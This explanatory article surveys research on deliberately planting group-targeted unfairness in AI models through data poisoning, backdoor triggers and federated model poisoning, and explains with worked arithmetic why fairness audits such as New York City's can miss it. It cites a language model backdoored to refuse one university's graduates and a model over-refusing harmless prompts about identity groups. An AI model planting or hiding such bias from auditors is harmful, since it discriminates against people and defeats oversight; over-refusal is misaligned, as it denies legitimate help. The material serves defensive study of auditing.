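# Deliberately planted unfairness: how adversaries turn AI models against chosen groups, and how to stop them

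## What is deliberately planted unfairness, and how is unfairness measured?

Deliberately planted unfairness occurs when someone intentionally makes an AI model treat a chosen group of people worse than others. Suppose a company uses a model to decide which job applications a recruiter will read and which will be rejected. The model finds good candidates and passes them on at nearly the same rate from every ethnic group. But whoever prepared its training data trained it to usually reject applicants from one group, however good they are, when their covering letter contains a certain stock phrase. The phrase has no effect in anyone else's letter. The applicants the adversary wants to harm are the target group, and everyone else is the comparison group.

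This company is invented, but researchers have built a similar model. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, trained a language model to refuse to summarise the CVs of one university's graduates. A hiring pipeline that relied on those summaries then rejected many of these graduates while selecting identical CVs from another school, which created a gap of 27 percentage points in selection rates.

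An adversary of this kind wants to do harm while keeping the model in use. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) formulates this as an optimisation problem in which the adversary maximises the disparity against a protected group while keeping overall performance acceptable. A model that fails everybody is soon replaced, but if it fails only a small group, it can stay in service for as long as nobody checks that group's results.

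### Planted and accidental unfairness

Much of the unfairness that researchers find in AI models is accidental misalignment, meaning unwanted behaviour that nobody intended. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, give the example of annotators who keep mislabelling pictures of people with a certain skin colour. A model that learns from those labels will repeat the mistake. Safety training can have a similar side effect. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of ordinary language models, found that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos, because the model over-applied its safeguards to prominent identity groups.

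It is rarely possible to tell from a single output whether unfairness was planted or accidental. A refusal planted by an adversary reads the same to the user as one caused by clumsy safety training, and Solans and colleagues note that a few wrong labels can do the same damage by accident. Intent still matters because an adversary can choose where to put the fault and try to hide it. Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, point out that the usual repairs, such as rebalancing a dataset, all assume an honest training process and treat bias as an accident of the data.

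Some attackers deliberately use unfairness that they did not plant. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) describes an attacker who cannot tamper with the training data or the model, and instead exploits accidental biases that a deployed model already has. These attacks need different remedies because there is no tampering to find.

### Training, poisoning and backdoors

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. During training, a program runs the model on an example, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. For a hiring model, the examples might be old applications, each labelled "suitable" or "unsuitable".

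Language models go through more stages. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune it, which is a shorter round of training on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers and dangerous requests paired with polite refusals. Many developers leave the big model unchanged at this stage and train only an adapter, a small add-on file of weights that changes the model's behaviour. Developers then adjust the model further using human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those choices, and use its scores to steer the language model towards the kind of answer that people preferred.

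At each stage, a person who controls some of the data can influence what the model learns. Poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the adversary wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this data poisoning and uses the term model poisoning for attacks in which the adversary controls the model's weights directly. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the adversary controls, so 50 doctored applications among 5,000 make a rate of 1%.

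Poisoned data can make a model unfair all the time, or it can install a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, like the stock phrase in the covering letter. An ordinary backdoor does not discriminate between groups. *BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) reports that when a filter for toxic comments had a conventional backdoor, its accuracy differed by less than 0.2% between groups, because the trigger worked equally well on everybody's texts. To harm one group, the adversary has to teach the model to react when the trigger and the group appear together.

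A trigger can be an ordinary feature of a prompt, such as its topic or dialect. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) distinguish syntactic triggers, which are specific words or symbols, from semantic triggers, which are topics. A style of writing can also identify a group. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes poisoned examples that pair questions in African American Vernacular English with toxic, stereotyped answers, so the data never has to state anyone's race. In NIST's account of backdoors, the attacker controls both the training data and the later inputs, because someone must insert the trigger. Using a dialect or a common topic as the trigger makes the adversary's job easier, because users supply it themselves.

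### Four measures of unfairness

Claims about unfairness should be backed by a measurement, and the choice of measure matters. The table below shows invented decisions by the hiring model. Each row covers 100 applicants, 60 of them qualified.

| Applicants | Qualified, selected | Qualified, rejected | Unqualified, selected | Unqualified, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group, no phrase | 54 | 6 | 4 | 36 |
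| Target group, no phrase | 53 | 7 | 4 | 36 |
| Comparison group, with phrase | 54 | 6 | 4 | 36 |
| Target group, with phrase | 18 | 42 | 2 | 38 |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes:

demographic parity gap = |P(selected, given comparison group) − P(selected, given target group)|

Without the phrase, the model selects 58% of the comparison group and 57% of the target group, a gap of 1 point. With the phrase, it selects 58% and 20%, a gap of 38 points. Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) use the same formula, which they call statistical parity difference, in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*. It also works for chatbots if one counts an answer as the favourable outcome and a refusal as the unfavourable one, as Al Mamun and colleagues do. The formula ignores who is qualified, so a model that judges every individual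 correctly will still show a gap if one group has a larger share of qualified applicants.

Equalised odds takes qualifications into account. It compares the groups' true positive rates (the share of qualified applicants whom the model selects) and their false positive rates (the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects). One common way to get a single figure is to take the larger of the two differences:

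equalised odds gap = the larger of |TPR comparison − TPR target| and |FPR comparison − FPR target|

Without the phrase, the true positive rates are 54/60 (90%) and 53/60 (88.3%), and both false positive rates are 4/40 (10%), so the gap is 1.7 points. With the phrase, the target group's true positive rate drops to 18/60 (30%) and its false positive rate to 2/40 (5%). The differences between the groups are now 60 and 5 points, so the gap is 60 points. Mehrabi and colleagues report only the true positive difference, known as equality of opportunity.

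Research on backdoors mostly reports the accuracy gap:

accuracy gap = |accuracy on comparison group − accuracy on target group|

A decision is correct here if the model selects a qualified applicant or rejects an unqualified one. Without the trigger phrase, the model decides correctly for about 90% of the comparison group and 89% of the target group. With the phrase, those figures are about 90% and 56%. The clean gap is the difference in accuracy between the groups on ordinary inputs (1 point here), and the triggered gap is the difference on inputs that contain the trigger (34 points here). Some papers call these CBias and PBias. Luo and Shu define the adversary's goal as a clean gap near zero and a triggered gap as large as possible. An aggregate fairness audit compares average outcomes of a few broad groups over a sample of cases, so it measures the clean gap unless the sample happens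 to contain the trigger.

The accuracy gap also has a weakness, because it can be zero even when the model rejects everyone in the target group. Suppose that only 10 of 100 target-group applicants were qualified, and the model rejected all 100. It would be right about 90 of them, as it is for the comparison group in the table, so the accuracy gap would be zero. The equalised odds gap would be 90 points.

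The four-fifths rule comes from US employment regulation and uses a ratio:

selection ratio = selection rate of the group in question ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

The US agency that polices discrimination at work sets the threshold at 0.8. Under its guidelines, which date from 1978, enforcement agencies will generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The model's ratio is 0.98 (57/58) without the phrase and 0.34 (20/58) with it. When few people succeed, the ratio can reveal a large disparity even if the difference is small. If a firm selects 4% of one group and 2% of another, the demographic parity gap is only 2 points, but the ratio is 0.5.

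The guidelines treat the threshold as a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. For example, if three of five applicants are selected from one group and two of five from the other, the ratio is 0.67, but changing one decision could make it 1.

The ratio also depends on which decisions are counted together. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) applies it to pymetrics, a vendor whose algorithm recommends candidates to many employers, and argues for calculating it separately for each position. If the algorithm recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, men and women could still have identical overall recommendation rates.

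The rule's legal standing in the United States is now weak. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because liability for unequal results encourages employers to take race into account. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that final action was scheduled for November 2026, to take effect from January 2027. No final rule had been issued at the time of writing. The ratio is still as useful a measurement as before, and Solans and colleagues designed their attack to lower it.

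### Who could plant it, and why

An adversary needs a way in, and a modern model offers several.

- A contributor of public data can add or alter examples in a dataset that others download, such as the collection of two million public comments that Xue and colleagues describe as raw material for comment filters.
- A paid or volunteer rater can keep preferring answers that treat the target group worse, and so distort the reward model.
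- An uploader can put a tampered checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) or adapter on a sharing site such as Hugging Face, where developers pick it up and build on it.
- A participant in federated learning, in which many parties train one model together by sending updates to a central server, can send updates that carry the unfairness.
- An author of documents that a system retrieves can write slanted text about the target group, which the model then takes in before it answers, without any change to its weights.
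- An employee can alter data, labels or code from inside the company.
- The developer itself can build the unfairness in, and can then make the model look fair to an auditor, a practice known as fairwashing.

Attackers differ greatly in what they know and can reach, so a security researcher begins with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, what they can reach and what they know. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system and black-box if the attacker has little or none. The attacker in *BadFair* is relatively weak, able to tamper with a small part of a dataset but unaware of which model someone will train on it. Das and colleagues instead assume a developer who controls the whole training process. Earlier studies mostly kept to poisoning rates of 5% or less because an outsider must avoid notice, whereas a dishonest developer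 can poison all of the data.

These papers suggest motives an attacker might have, but none documents the motives of a real one. Solans and colleagues imagine a developer who wants to discriminate against certain people and picks the training data for a tool that predicts reoffending so as to bias it against them. Al Mamun and colleagues are concerned with censorship as well as bias, and one of their test models refused questions about the Democratic Party. Das and colleagues imagine a developer who wants to shift public sentiment for ideological reasons, and Xue and colleagues mention manipulating public opinion or creating chaos. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest profit from skewed credit or loan decisions. They also suggest sabotage, in which an adversary makes a government agency's model unfair to discredit it, and a company could do the same to a competitor.

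Sabotage would also require the unfairness to come out eventually, preferably at a time the attacker chooses, whereas someone who wants to exclude a group, or to profit from doing so, needs it to stay hidden for as long as possible.

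## Why can a fairness audit miss it?

To last, planted unfairness has to get past the model owner's checks, which often include an aggregate fairness audit. Such an audit can miss it in three ways. The harm may fall on so few people that the group's average hardly moves. The audit sample may contain no cases with the trigger. Or the auditor may compare the wrong groups, for example men with women when the target group is women over 50. Any of these can happen even if the provider answers the auditor honestly, and Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that some providers may not.

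### How an average dilutes the harm

Suppose a model approves a share p of each group's applications on ordinary inputs. A share s of the target group's applications contain the trigger, and the approval rate for those applications is lower by d. The target group's overall approval rate is then:

(1 − s) × p + s × (p − d) = p − s × d

The comparison group's rate is still p. Subtracting one rate from the other leaves s × d, so:

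visible gap = share of the target group's cases that meet the trigger × drop in favourable outcomes for those cases

A drop of 50 points therefore shows up in full only if every application from the target group contains the trigger. The formula assumes that the two groups' approval rates are equal without the trigger. If the model already slightly favours the target group, the planted harm can improve the audit result by bringing the two rates closer together.

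In a hypothetical audit of 10,000 applications, 1,000 come from the target group. The model normally approves 60% of applications from each group. The trigger occurs in 2% of the target group's applications, and the model approves only 10% of those.

| Applications | Number | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 9,000 | 5,400 | 60% |
| Target group, no trigger | 980 | 588 | 60% |
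| Target group, with trigger | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Target group, all | 1,000 | 590 | 59% |

The visible gap is 2% × 50 points, or 1 point. The impact ratio (another name for the selection ratio in the four-fifths rule) is 59/60, or 0.98, far above the threshold of 0.8. Yet 20 people faced a 50-point drop in their chance of approval, and about ten of them were denied an approval they would otherwise have received.

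Chance alone could easily produce a gap this small. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one random sample to another, is:

√(0.59 × 0.41 ÷ 1,000 + 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 9,000) ≈ 0.016, or about 1.6 points

A perfectly fair model would show a gap of at least 1 point, in either direction, in more than half of audits this size.

The auditor could collect more data. Statisticians often design a test to have a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power), which requires the real gap to be about 2.8 standard errors. If the two groups keep the same proportions, the number of target-group cases must be at least:

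2.8² × (0.59 × 0.41 + 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 9) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 21,000

The audit would also need about 190,000 comparison cases. Halving the visible gap quadruples the sample needed, so detecting a trigger that appears in 1% of the target group's applications would require about 84,000 cases from that group.

The same arithmetic shows how much harm an adversary could hide in the original audit. With 1,000 target-group cases, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 4.6 points, and the trigger must affect about 9% of the target group to produce a gap that large. An auditor who relied on the four-fifths rule alone would miss far more, because the trigger could affect 24% of the group before the group's approval rate fell to 48%, which is four-fifths of 60%.

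An auditor who knew which 20 applications were affected would have strong evidence of unfairness. If the model were treating them normally, the chance of two or fewer approvals would be about 1 in 200,000. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates that even in a group of ten, eight refusals are statistically significant if the model refuses 40% of the whole population.

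But the auditor does not know the phrase, and someone who tests thousands of phrases will get many false alarms. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The evidence from these 20 applications would still be significant after about 10,000 tests, but a large set of covering letters contains far more distinct phrases than that.

### When the sample lacks the trigger

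An audit can't detect planted unfairness if the trigger never occurs in its sample, even if the sample is large. The share s is then zero, so the visible gap is zero no matter how badly the model treats people when the trigger is present. Xue and colleagues make this point about existing fairness evaluations, which mostly use ordinary test data, and their measurements with and without a trigger support it.

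An adversary who adds the trigger to inputs themselves can wait until the audit is over to do so. Real past cases then won't contain the trigger, and artificial test cases won't either unless the auditor guesses the phrase. Submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent ethnicity doesn't help, because neither application contains the trigger.

A trigger that occurs naturally but rarely is less of a problem for auditors. If it appears in one in 1,000 of the target group's applications, a random sample of 1,000 of them has a 37% chance of containing no example. A larger sample soon solves that, although the few triggered cases are still diluted by the rest. Triggers such as a dialect or a common topic are riskier for the adversary because they appear in any representative sample often enough to produce a visible gap.

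### Comparing the wrong groups

An auditor can also have plenty of affected cases and still sort them in a way that hides the harm. In this invented example, four groups of equal size apply for a loan:

| Approval rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic group A | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Ethnic group B | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Both ethnic groups | 60% | 60% | 60% |

An auditor finds no gap between men and women or between the two ethnic groups. The gap appears only when the auditor compares combinations of gender and ethnicity, such as women in group A, because the model approves some combinations half as often as others. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) call this "fairness gerrymandering" and note that it can be intentional or inadvertent. Their example is a model that approves only black men and white women. They also found milder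 versions in models they had trained on real data by standard methods, so a result like this doesn't prove that an adversary was involved.

The cancellation is perfect only because the model favours some people as well as harming others. If an adversary cut the approval rate of women in group A from 60% to 40% and left everyone else at 60%, women as a whole would average 50%, and the auditor would see a 10-point gap between the sexes. An adversary targeting a small group would not need to favour anyone else. If the targeted women made up only 5% of all women, the same 20-point cut would lower the women's average by 1 point.

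### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

Kearns and colleagues propose that auditors check every subgroup that a chosen set of protected attributes can define. For each one, the auditor multiplies the subgroup's share of the population by the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate. The model passes if no result exceeds a limit, γ:

share of population in subgroup × |subgroup's approval rate − overall approval rate| ≤ γ

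In the loan example, every broad group scores zero but every intersection scores 5 points (25% × 20 points), so the model would fail if the limit were 2 points.

Auditing is difficult because there are so many subgroups that finding the worst one takes a long time. A subgroup can require a yes on an attribute, require a no, or ignore it, so d yes-or-no attributes give up to 3^d subgroups (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025, *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*). Eighteen attributes give about 387 million. Getting enough data is a smaller obstacle because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, the amount needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

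They prove that this search is as hard as weak agnostic learning, a problem in which a program must find a simple rule that predicts labels better than guessing, even when no rule predicts them perfectly. The two problems are related because, if the rule "female and over 50" helps predict whom a model rejects, the model treats people who fit that rule differently from others. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can solve every case of this problem in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This holds even if each subgroup is a simple combination of attributes.

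Finding unfair subgroups in real data is often easier than in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues used fast linear regression as a shortcut to search for them across 18 protected attributes in a dataset on crime in US communities. It worked well enough to audit models and train fairer ones. But the shortcut isn't guaranteed to find the worst subgroup, and a capable adversary might look for one it tends to miss.

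The method has two more serious limits when unfairness is planted. First, it gives small groups very little weight. The 20 applicants in the audit example are 0.2% of the sample, so their 50-point gap scores only 0.1 point. Kearns and colleagues consider this weighting necessary because nobody can estimate rates reliably for tiny groups. Ferrara and colleagues quote earlier critics who object that it leaves small groups unprotected even when the model treats them very unfairly.

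The audit is also limited to subgroups defined by protected attributes, such as race and age. The auditor need not see the model's other inputs or even know that they exist, so the search does not cover a group defined by a phrase in a covering letter. Checking every possible group would not work either because, as Kearns and colleagues remark, any imperfect model is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. The auditor therefore has to decide beforehand what kinds of group to consider.

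Much of the later research concerns uncertainty about small groups. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) calculate bounds that hold for many subgroups at once, and apply them to 58 combinations of race, gender and age in COMPAS, a US tool that predicts reoffending. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) do a similar job several orders of magnitude faster by avoiding repeated resampling of the data. They found that COMPAS predicted reoffending unusually often for African-American men under 25 and unusually rarely for white women.

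Němeček and colleagues use optimisation software to find the subgroup whose share of the approved cases differs most from its share of the rejected ones, without listing every subgroup. Developers can run this search with an open toolkit, *humancompatible.detect* (2025). The search can also miss a small subgroup, because its two shares may differ only slightly. In the audit example, the 20 affected applicants make up 0.03% of the approved cases and 0.45% of the rejected ones, a gap of less than half a percentage point.

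Ferrara and colleagues drop the weighting by size and instead test whether each subgroup's gap could be due to chance, with a separate method for small groups. They also calculate how small a group can be before an audit can no longer show unfairness towards it. If a model refuses 90% of people, as a hiring filter might, an auditor cannot demonstrate unfairness towards a group of fewer than 35, even if the model refuses all of them.

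*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds on that test. It counts only the part of a gap that exceeds what chance could explain, so a gap counts as zero if its confidence interval includes zero. This is sensible for developers who don't want to sacrifice accuracy to repair differences that are only noise, but it is less reassuring if someone has deliberately kept the gap small. In the audit example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.2 to 4.2 points, so the measured unfairness would be zero. Tang and colleagues go further and issue a "certificate of fairness" whenever the interval includes zero. That name overstates the result, since the interval may include zero only because the sample was small.

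### What New York City's audit rule would catch

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The auditor must calculate a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead of the selection rate. The employer must publish a summary of the results. The auditor normally uses records of the tool's real decisions, but may use test data if there are too few records.

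This would expose a hiring model that behaved like the loan model above. The ratios for sex and for ethnicity would both be 1, but women in group A would have an intersectional ratio of 40/80, or 0.5. Finer comparisons matter in practice. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 of these audits for *Auditing the Audits* and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by intersection, rather than from comparing men with women.

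The rule would not expose the diluted harm in the audit example, where the ratio was 0.98. The city's sample table has almost the same figure, 0.979, for a tool that selects 48% of men and 47% of women. The rule also doesn't require anyone to look for triggers, and the city has set no requirements for test data. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function and another had used test data that gave every group the same selection rate, so neither exercise could reveal much about the tool.

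The required categories leave out many possible target groups, including older people and disabled people. An audit under this law would not compare graduates of different universities, so it could easily miss the attack by Al Mamun and colleagues on one university's alumni. The auditor may also omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, although the published summary must still give that category's size and selection rate.

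Pooling data from several employers can dilute the gap further. Employers that use the same tool can share one audit, even if they hire for different kinds of job. Suppose an adversary tampers with only one employer's copy, lowering the target group's selection rate there by 30 percentage points. If that employer supplies a tenth of the group's cases, the group's pooled selection rate falls by only 3 points.

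Missing information can hide much larger differences. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the calculation leaves those applicants out. Suppose another 250 people in the audit example had not stated their ethnicity. If they all belonged to the target group and the model rejected them all, the group's true approval rate would be 590/1,250, or 47%, and the ratio would be 0.79 instead of 0.98. Gerchick and colleagues made similar calculations for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, compared with 28% if they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others.

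The law can also produce false alarms, because the city has not defined statistical significance. One of the city's sample tables gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33, but it includes only 12 Asian women, and three of them scored above the median. If each had an even chance of scoring above the median, three or fewer would do so about 7% of the time.

Under the rule, an audit stays valid for a year even if the vendor updates the model, so an adversary could add a backdoor the day after the tool passes. Frequent retesting would take a lot of data. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) finds that checking demographic parity when a model may change can take more samples than learning or reconstructing the model itself, even when the set of possible models is finite.

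This law sets no minimum ratio and requires no action on the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

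## Can poisoned training data turn a classifier against one group?

Yes, researchers have done this repeatedly with small classifiers, mostly on public datasets about credit, income and crime. In the simplest attacks, the adversary poisons the training data so that the finished model treats the target group worse on ordinary inputs, without a trigger. The adversary does not need to alter inputs later, but the unfairness is also present in any sample an auditor draws.

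### The two-level problem

The adversary chooses some training records, but someone else's training program decides what to learn from them. To plan an attack, the adversary therefore has to solve one problem inside another:

outer problem: choose poisoned records P so that the model M(P) has the largest possible group gap and near-normal accuracy

inner problem: M(P) is the model with the lowest training error on the honest records plus P

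Trying every possible P would mean retraining the model each time. Solans and colleagues avoided this by using calculus to work out how a small change to one poisoned record would shift the trained weights, and how that shift would change decisions about each group. Their program then moved the record in the direction that did the most harm, and repeated this until the harm stopped growing. It kept every feature within the range of the real data.

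The selection ratio changes in jumps as individual decisions flip, so it is hard to optimise. Solans and colleagues replaced it with a smoother score that counted the favourable outcome as correct for every disadvantaged person and the unfavourable outcome as correct for every advantaged person. They then looked for poisoned training data that made the model score as badly as possible. The score didn't include real accuracy, so they could only check afterwards how much accuracy the model had lost.

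### The first attacks, 2020 and 2021

Solans and colleagues tested the attack on synthetic data and on COMPAS records of 6,167 offenders from Broward County, Florida. Adding more poisoned data made the classifier more unfair, with a smaller effect on its accuracy. An older attack designed only to cause errors widened the gap between groups much less, so the unfairness is not just a by-product of bad data.

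They also tried the attack without access to the target model. They optimised the poison against a substitute, a logistic regression trained on similar data, and then used it on other types of model. It worked well against naive Bayes and support vector machines, but less well against decision trees and random forests. Above about 20% poison, this black-box attack gave erratic results, and accuracy sometimes fell far enough for the owner to notice.

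Mehrabi and colleagues introduced two more attacks in the same year. Their influence attack also uses calculus, but it aims to make a classifier's score for each person depend as strongly as possible on that person's group. In a simple classifier, the score is the person's distance from the boundary between the favourable and unfavourable outcomes. A setting lets the attacker decide how much to damage accuracy as well.

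The anchoring attack needs no calculus and runs much faster. In a hiring dataset, the attacker might pick a woman labelled "suitable" and add near-copies of her record labelled "unsuitable", then do the opposite with a man labelled "unsuitable". A model trained on this data learns to reject women like her and accept men like him. The attacker can pick the targets at random, or choose people who resemble many others in the dataset so that each false label affects more people.

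Mehrabi and colleagues compared these attacks on three datasets, with gender as the protected attribute. The influence attack widened the gap most. The anchoring attack was subtler but usually still beat the objective used by Solans and colleagues. That comparison was indirect, because Mehrabi's team put the objective into their own attack program instead of running the original one.

Developers can train a model under a constraint that limits the gap between groups. In *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, Van, Du and colleagues (2021) attacked such models. Their attacker could see the training data and knew both the type of model and the constraint. The researchers added 211 poisoned records to 2,111 clean ones from COMPAS, so poisoned records made up 9% of the training set. In the most effective version, which altered one feature of each candidate record, the equalised odds gap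 between black and white defendants rose from 10.8 to 19.5 points, and accuracy fell from 95.0% to 90.8%. When the constraint limited the demographic parity gap instead, that gap rose from 17.5 to 24.6 points and accuracy barely changed.

Another version of the attack added only genuine records with their true labels, chosen for their effect on the model, so no check for false data could have caught it. But it served the attacker poorly, since the equalised odds gap rose by less than 2 points while accuracy fell by almost 10.

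Even before an attack, a model would be less accurate on ordinary cases than these figures suggest. Van and colleagues drew their clean and test data from the 60% of cases that were easiest for a first model to classify, and let the attacker choose from the hard ones.

### Attacking a narrow subgroup

These attacks all disadvantage one broad group relative to another, but *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on much smaller groups. The attacker cannot see the training data or the model's weights and can only add records, but has a separate dataset from the same population. The attacker takes the target subgroup's records from that dataset, gives them all the wrong label, and adds them to the training data.

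One of the datasets Jagielski and colleagues used was UCI Adult, which has about 49,000 records and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They divided people by education, race and gender, and attacked subgroups of 10 to 100 records. For Black women who were high-school graduates, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

The attack on these women had size α = 2, where

α = number of poisoned records ÷ number of genuine training records from the target subgroup

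So there were two poisoned records for each genuine one. The poisoning rate depends on g, the subgroup's share of the honest data:

poisoning rate = αg ÷ (1 + αg)

An attack of size 2, meaning two poisoned points for each clean point from the target group, needs a poisoning rate of 1% if the group makes up 0.5% of the data, and 50% if it makes up half. This is the main reason a small group is an easier target for someone with little access to the data.

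The fall in accuracy may include errors in people's favour. Every poisoned record carries the opposite of the subgroup's usual label. Only about a quarter of the people in UCI Adult earn more than $50,000, so the extra errors were probably predictions that these women earned more than they did. A lender using the model might have approved more of their applications.

An adversary can cause a particular harm by choosing which way to falsify the labels. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) tested this on a set of chest X-rays, targeting 17 groups of patients defined by age, sex or both. The researchers attacked one group at a time, changing the labels on 5% to 100% of its pneumonia images from "pneumonia" to "no finding" so that the model would learn to miss the disease in those patients.

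Poisoned training data can make a model less accurate for a subgroup even if no input states who belongs to it. Jagielski and colleagues poisoned a model that predicted gender from photographs of faces alone, and its accuracy for one age group of Latino and Middle Eastern people fell from 100% to 60%.

Large models were usually easier to attack. When Jagielski and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an image model, an attack of size 1 cut accuracy by an average of 13 points in the five worst-hit subgroups. When they retrained all 134 million weights, the average was 39 points. The researchers had found these subgroups by grouping similar images, which generally worked better than choosing people by race or age. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) found the same trend in 1,626 poisoning experiments on images and text, and attributes it to larger models memorising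 more about rare kinds of example. A model that judges a small subgroup mainly by that subgroup's own examples will follow the false labels once they outnumber the true ones.

### A stronger attack that costs accuracy

*Adversarial Bias* describes an attack on broad groups that does not require calculus, so it also works on models such as decision trees. The attacker wants a model that decides by group alone, giving everyone in the advantaged group the favourable outcome and everyone in the other group the unfavourable one. The attacker trains a substitute model and finds real people whose predicted outcomes don't fit that pattern, then adds copies of them to the training data with labels that do fit, retrains the substitute and repeats. In each round, the program chooses which of the two groups to add to. *Adversarial Bias* also proves that, with unlimited poisoned data, a related method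 always makes a naive Bayes classifier completely unfair.

The experiments used the German credit (800 records), drug use (1,500) and COMPAS (5,771) datasets, with gender as the protected attribute, and covered four types of model and a range of poisoning budgets. The paper compares the new method only with the two anchoring attacks, although Mehrabi and colleagues had found their influence attack stronger.

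The main results are for a budget of 100%, or one poisoned record for every clean one, which makes the poisoning rate 50%. The table compares the changes on COMPAS, in percentage points, with those for random anchoring when the attacker picked the most unfair result.

| Model | New attack: parity gap | New attack: accuracy | Anchoring: parity gap | Anchoring: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | +77.6 | −41.9 | +25.9 | −6.5 |
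| Logistic regression | +76.8 | −28.1 | +60.8 | −13.4 |
| Decision tree | +77.5 | −30.6 | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | +11.4 | −4.4 | +4.4 | −5.5 |

The new attack clearly causes more unfairness, and in four of the 12 combinations of dataset and model the equalised odds gap reached its maximum of 100 points. The paper's description of the attack as stealthy is hard to accept at this level of poisoning, because accuracy fell by at least 18 points in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was the nearest-neighbour model on COMPAS, where the parity gap grew by only 11 points.

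This loss of accuracy is hard to avoid when the unfairness is so extreme. In the COMPAS data, 65% of the advantaged gender and 53% of the other have the favourable label. A model that gave the favourable label to everyone of the advantaged gender and no one else would be right about only 51% of people. An adversary who needs accuracy to look normal has to accept a smaller gap or a smaller target group.

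### Poisoning a jointly trained model

In federated learning, nobody else sees a participant's training data, so a dishonest participant doesn't have to disguise false records. It can simply train its copy of the model to be unfair, which NIST would class as model poisoning.

Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, provide the strongest evidence for this route, with five datasets and seven ways of combining the updates. In most of their experiments, one or two of ten participants were malicious. An honest participant's training reduces prediction error. A malicious one minimises

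prediction error − λ × group gap

where λ sets how much weight unfairness gets. The resulting update still helps the model predict well, so it doesn't stand out as a damaging one would.

The table shows the demographic parity gap on UCI Adult, in percentage points.

| How the server combines updates | No attack | One attacker | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average (FedAvg) | 37.1 | 44.3 | 49.8 |
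| Average without extreme values (trimmed mean) | 37.5 | 41.4 | 43.2 |
| The single most typical update (Krum) | 26.7 | 38.3 | 38.9 |
| Average weighted by fairness (FairFed) | 36.8 | 44.2 | 49.8 |
| Fairness built into local training (FairTrade) | 2.0 | 4.9 | 8.4 |

Accuracy never fell by much more than 1 point in these cases, and it sometimes rose. The rules that discard unusual updates reduced the damage from two attackers but did not prevent it. FairFed did no better than a plain average, because it corrects for differences between honest participants' data, and here the data were similar. FairTrade kept the gap far smaller than the others did, although two attackers still quadrupled it.

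The attack was harder to hide when each participant's data covered different kinds of people, as might happen with banks in different regions. In that case, with a plain average, a single attacker raised the gap from 31.4 to 59.1 points, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 59.6%.

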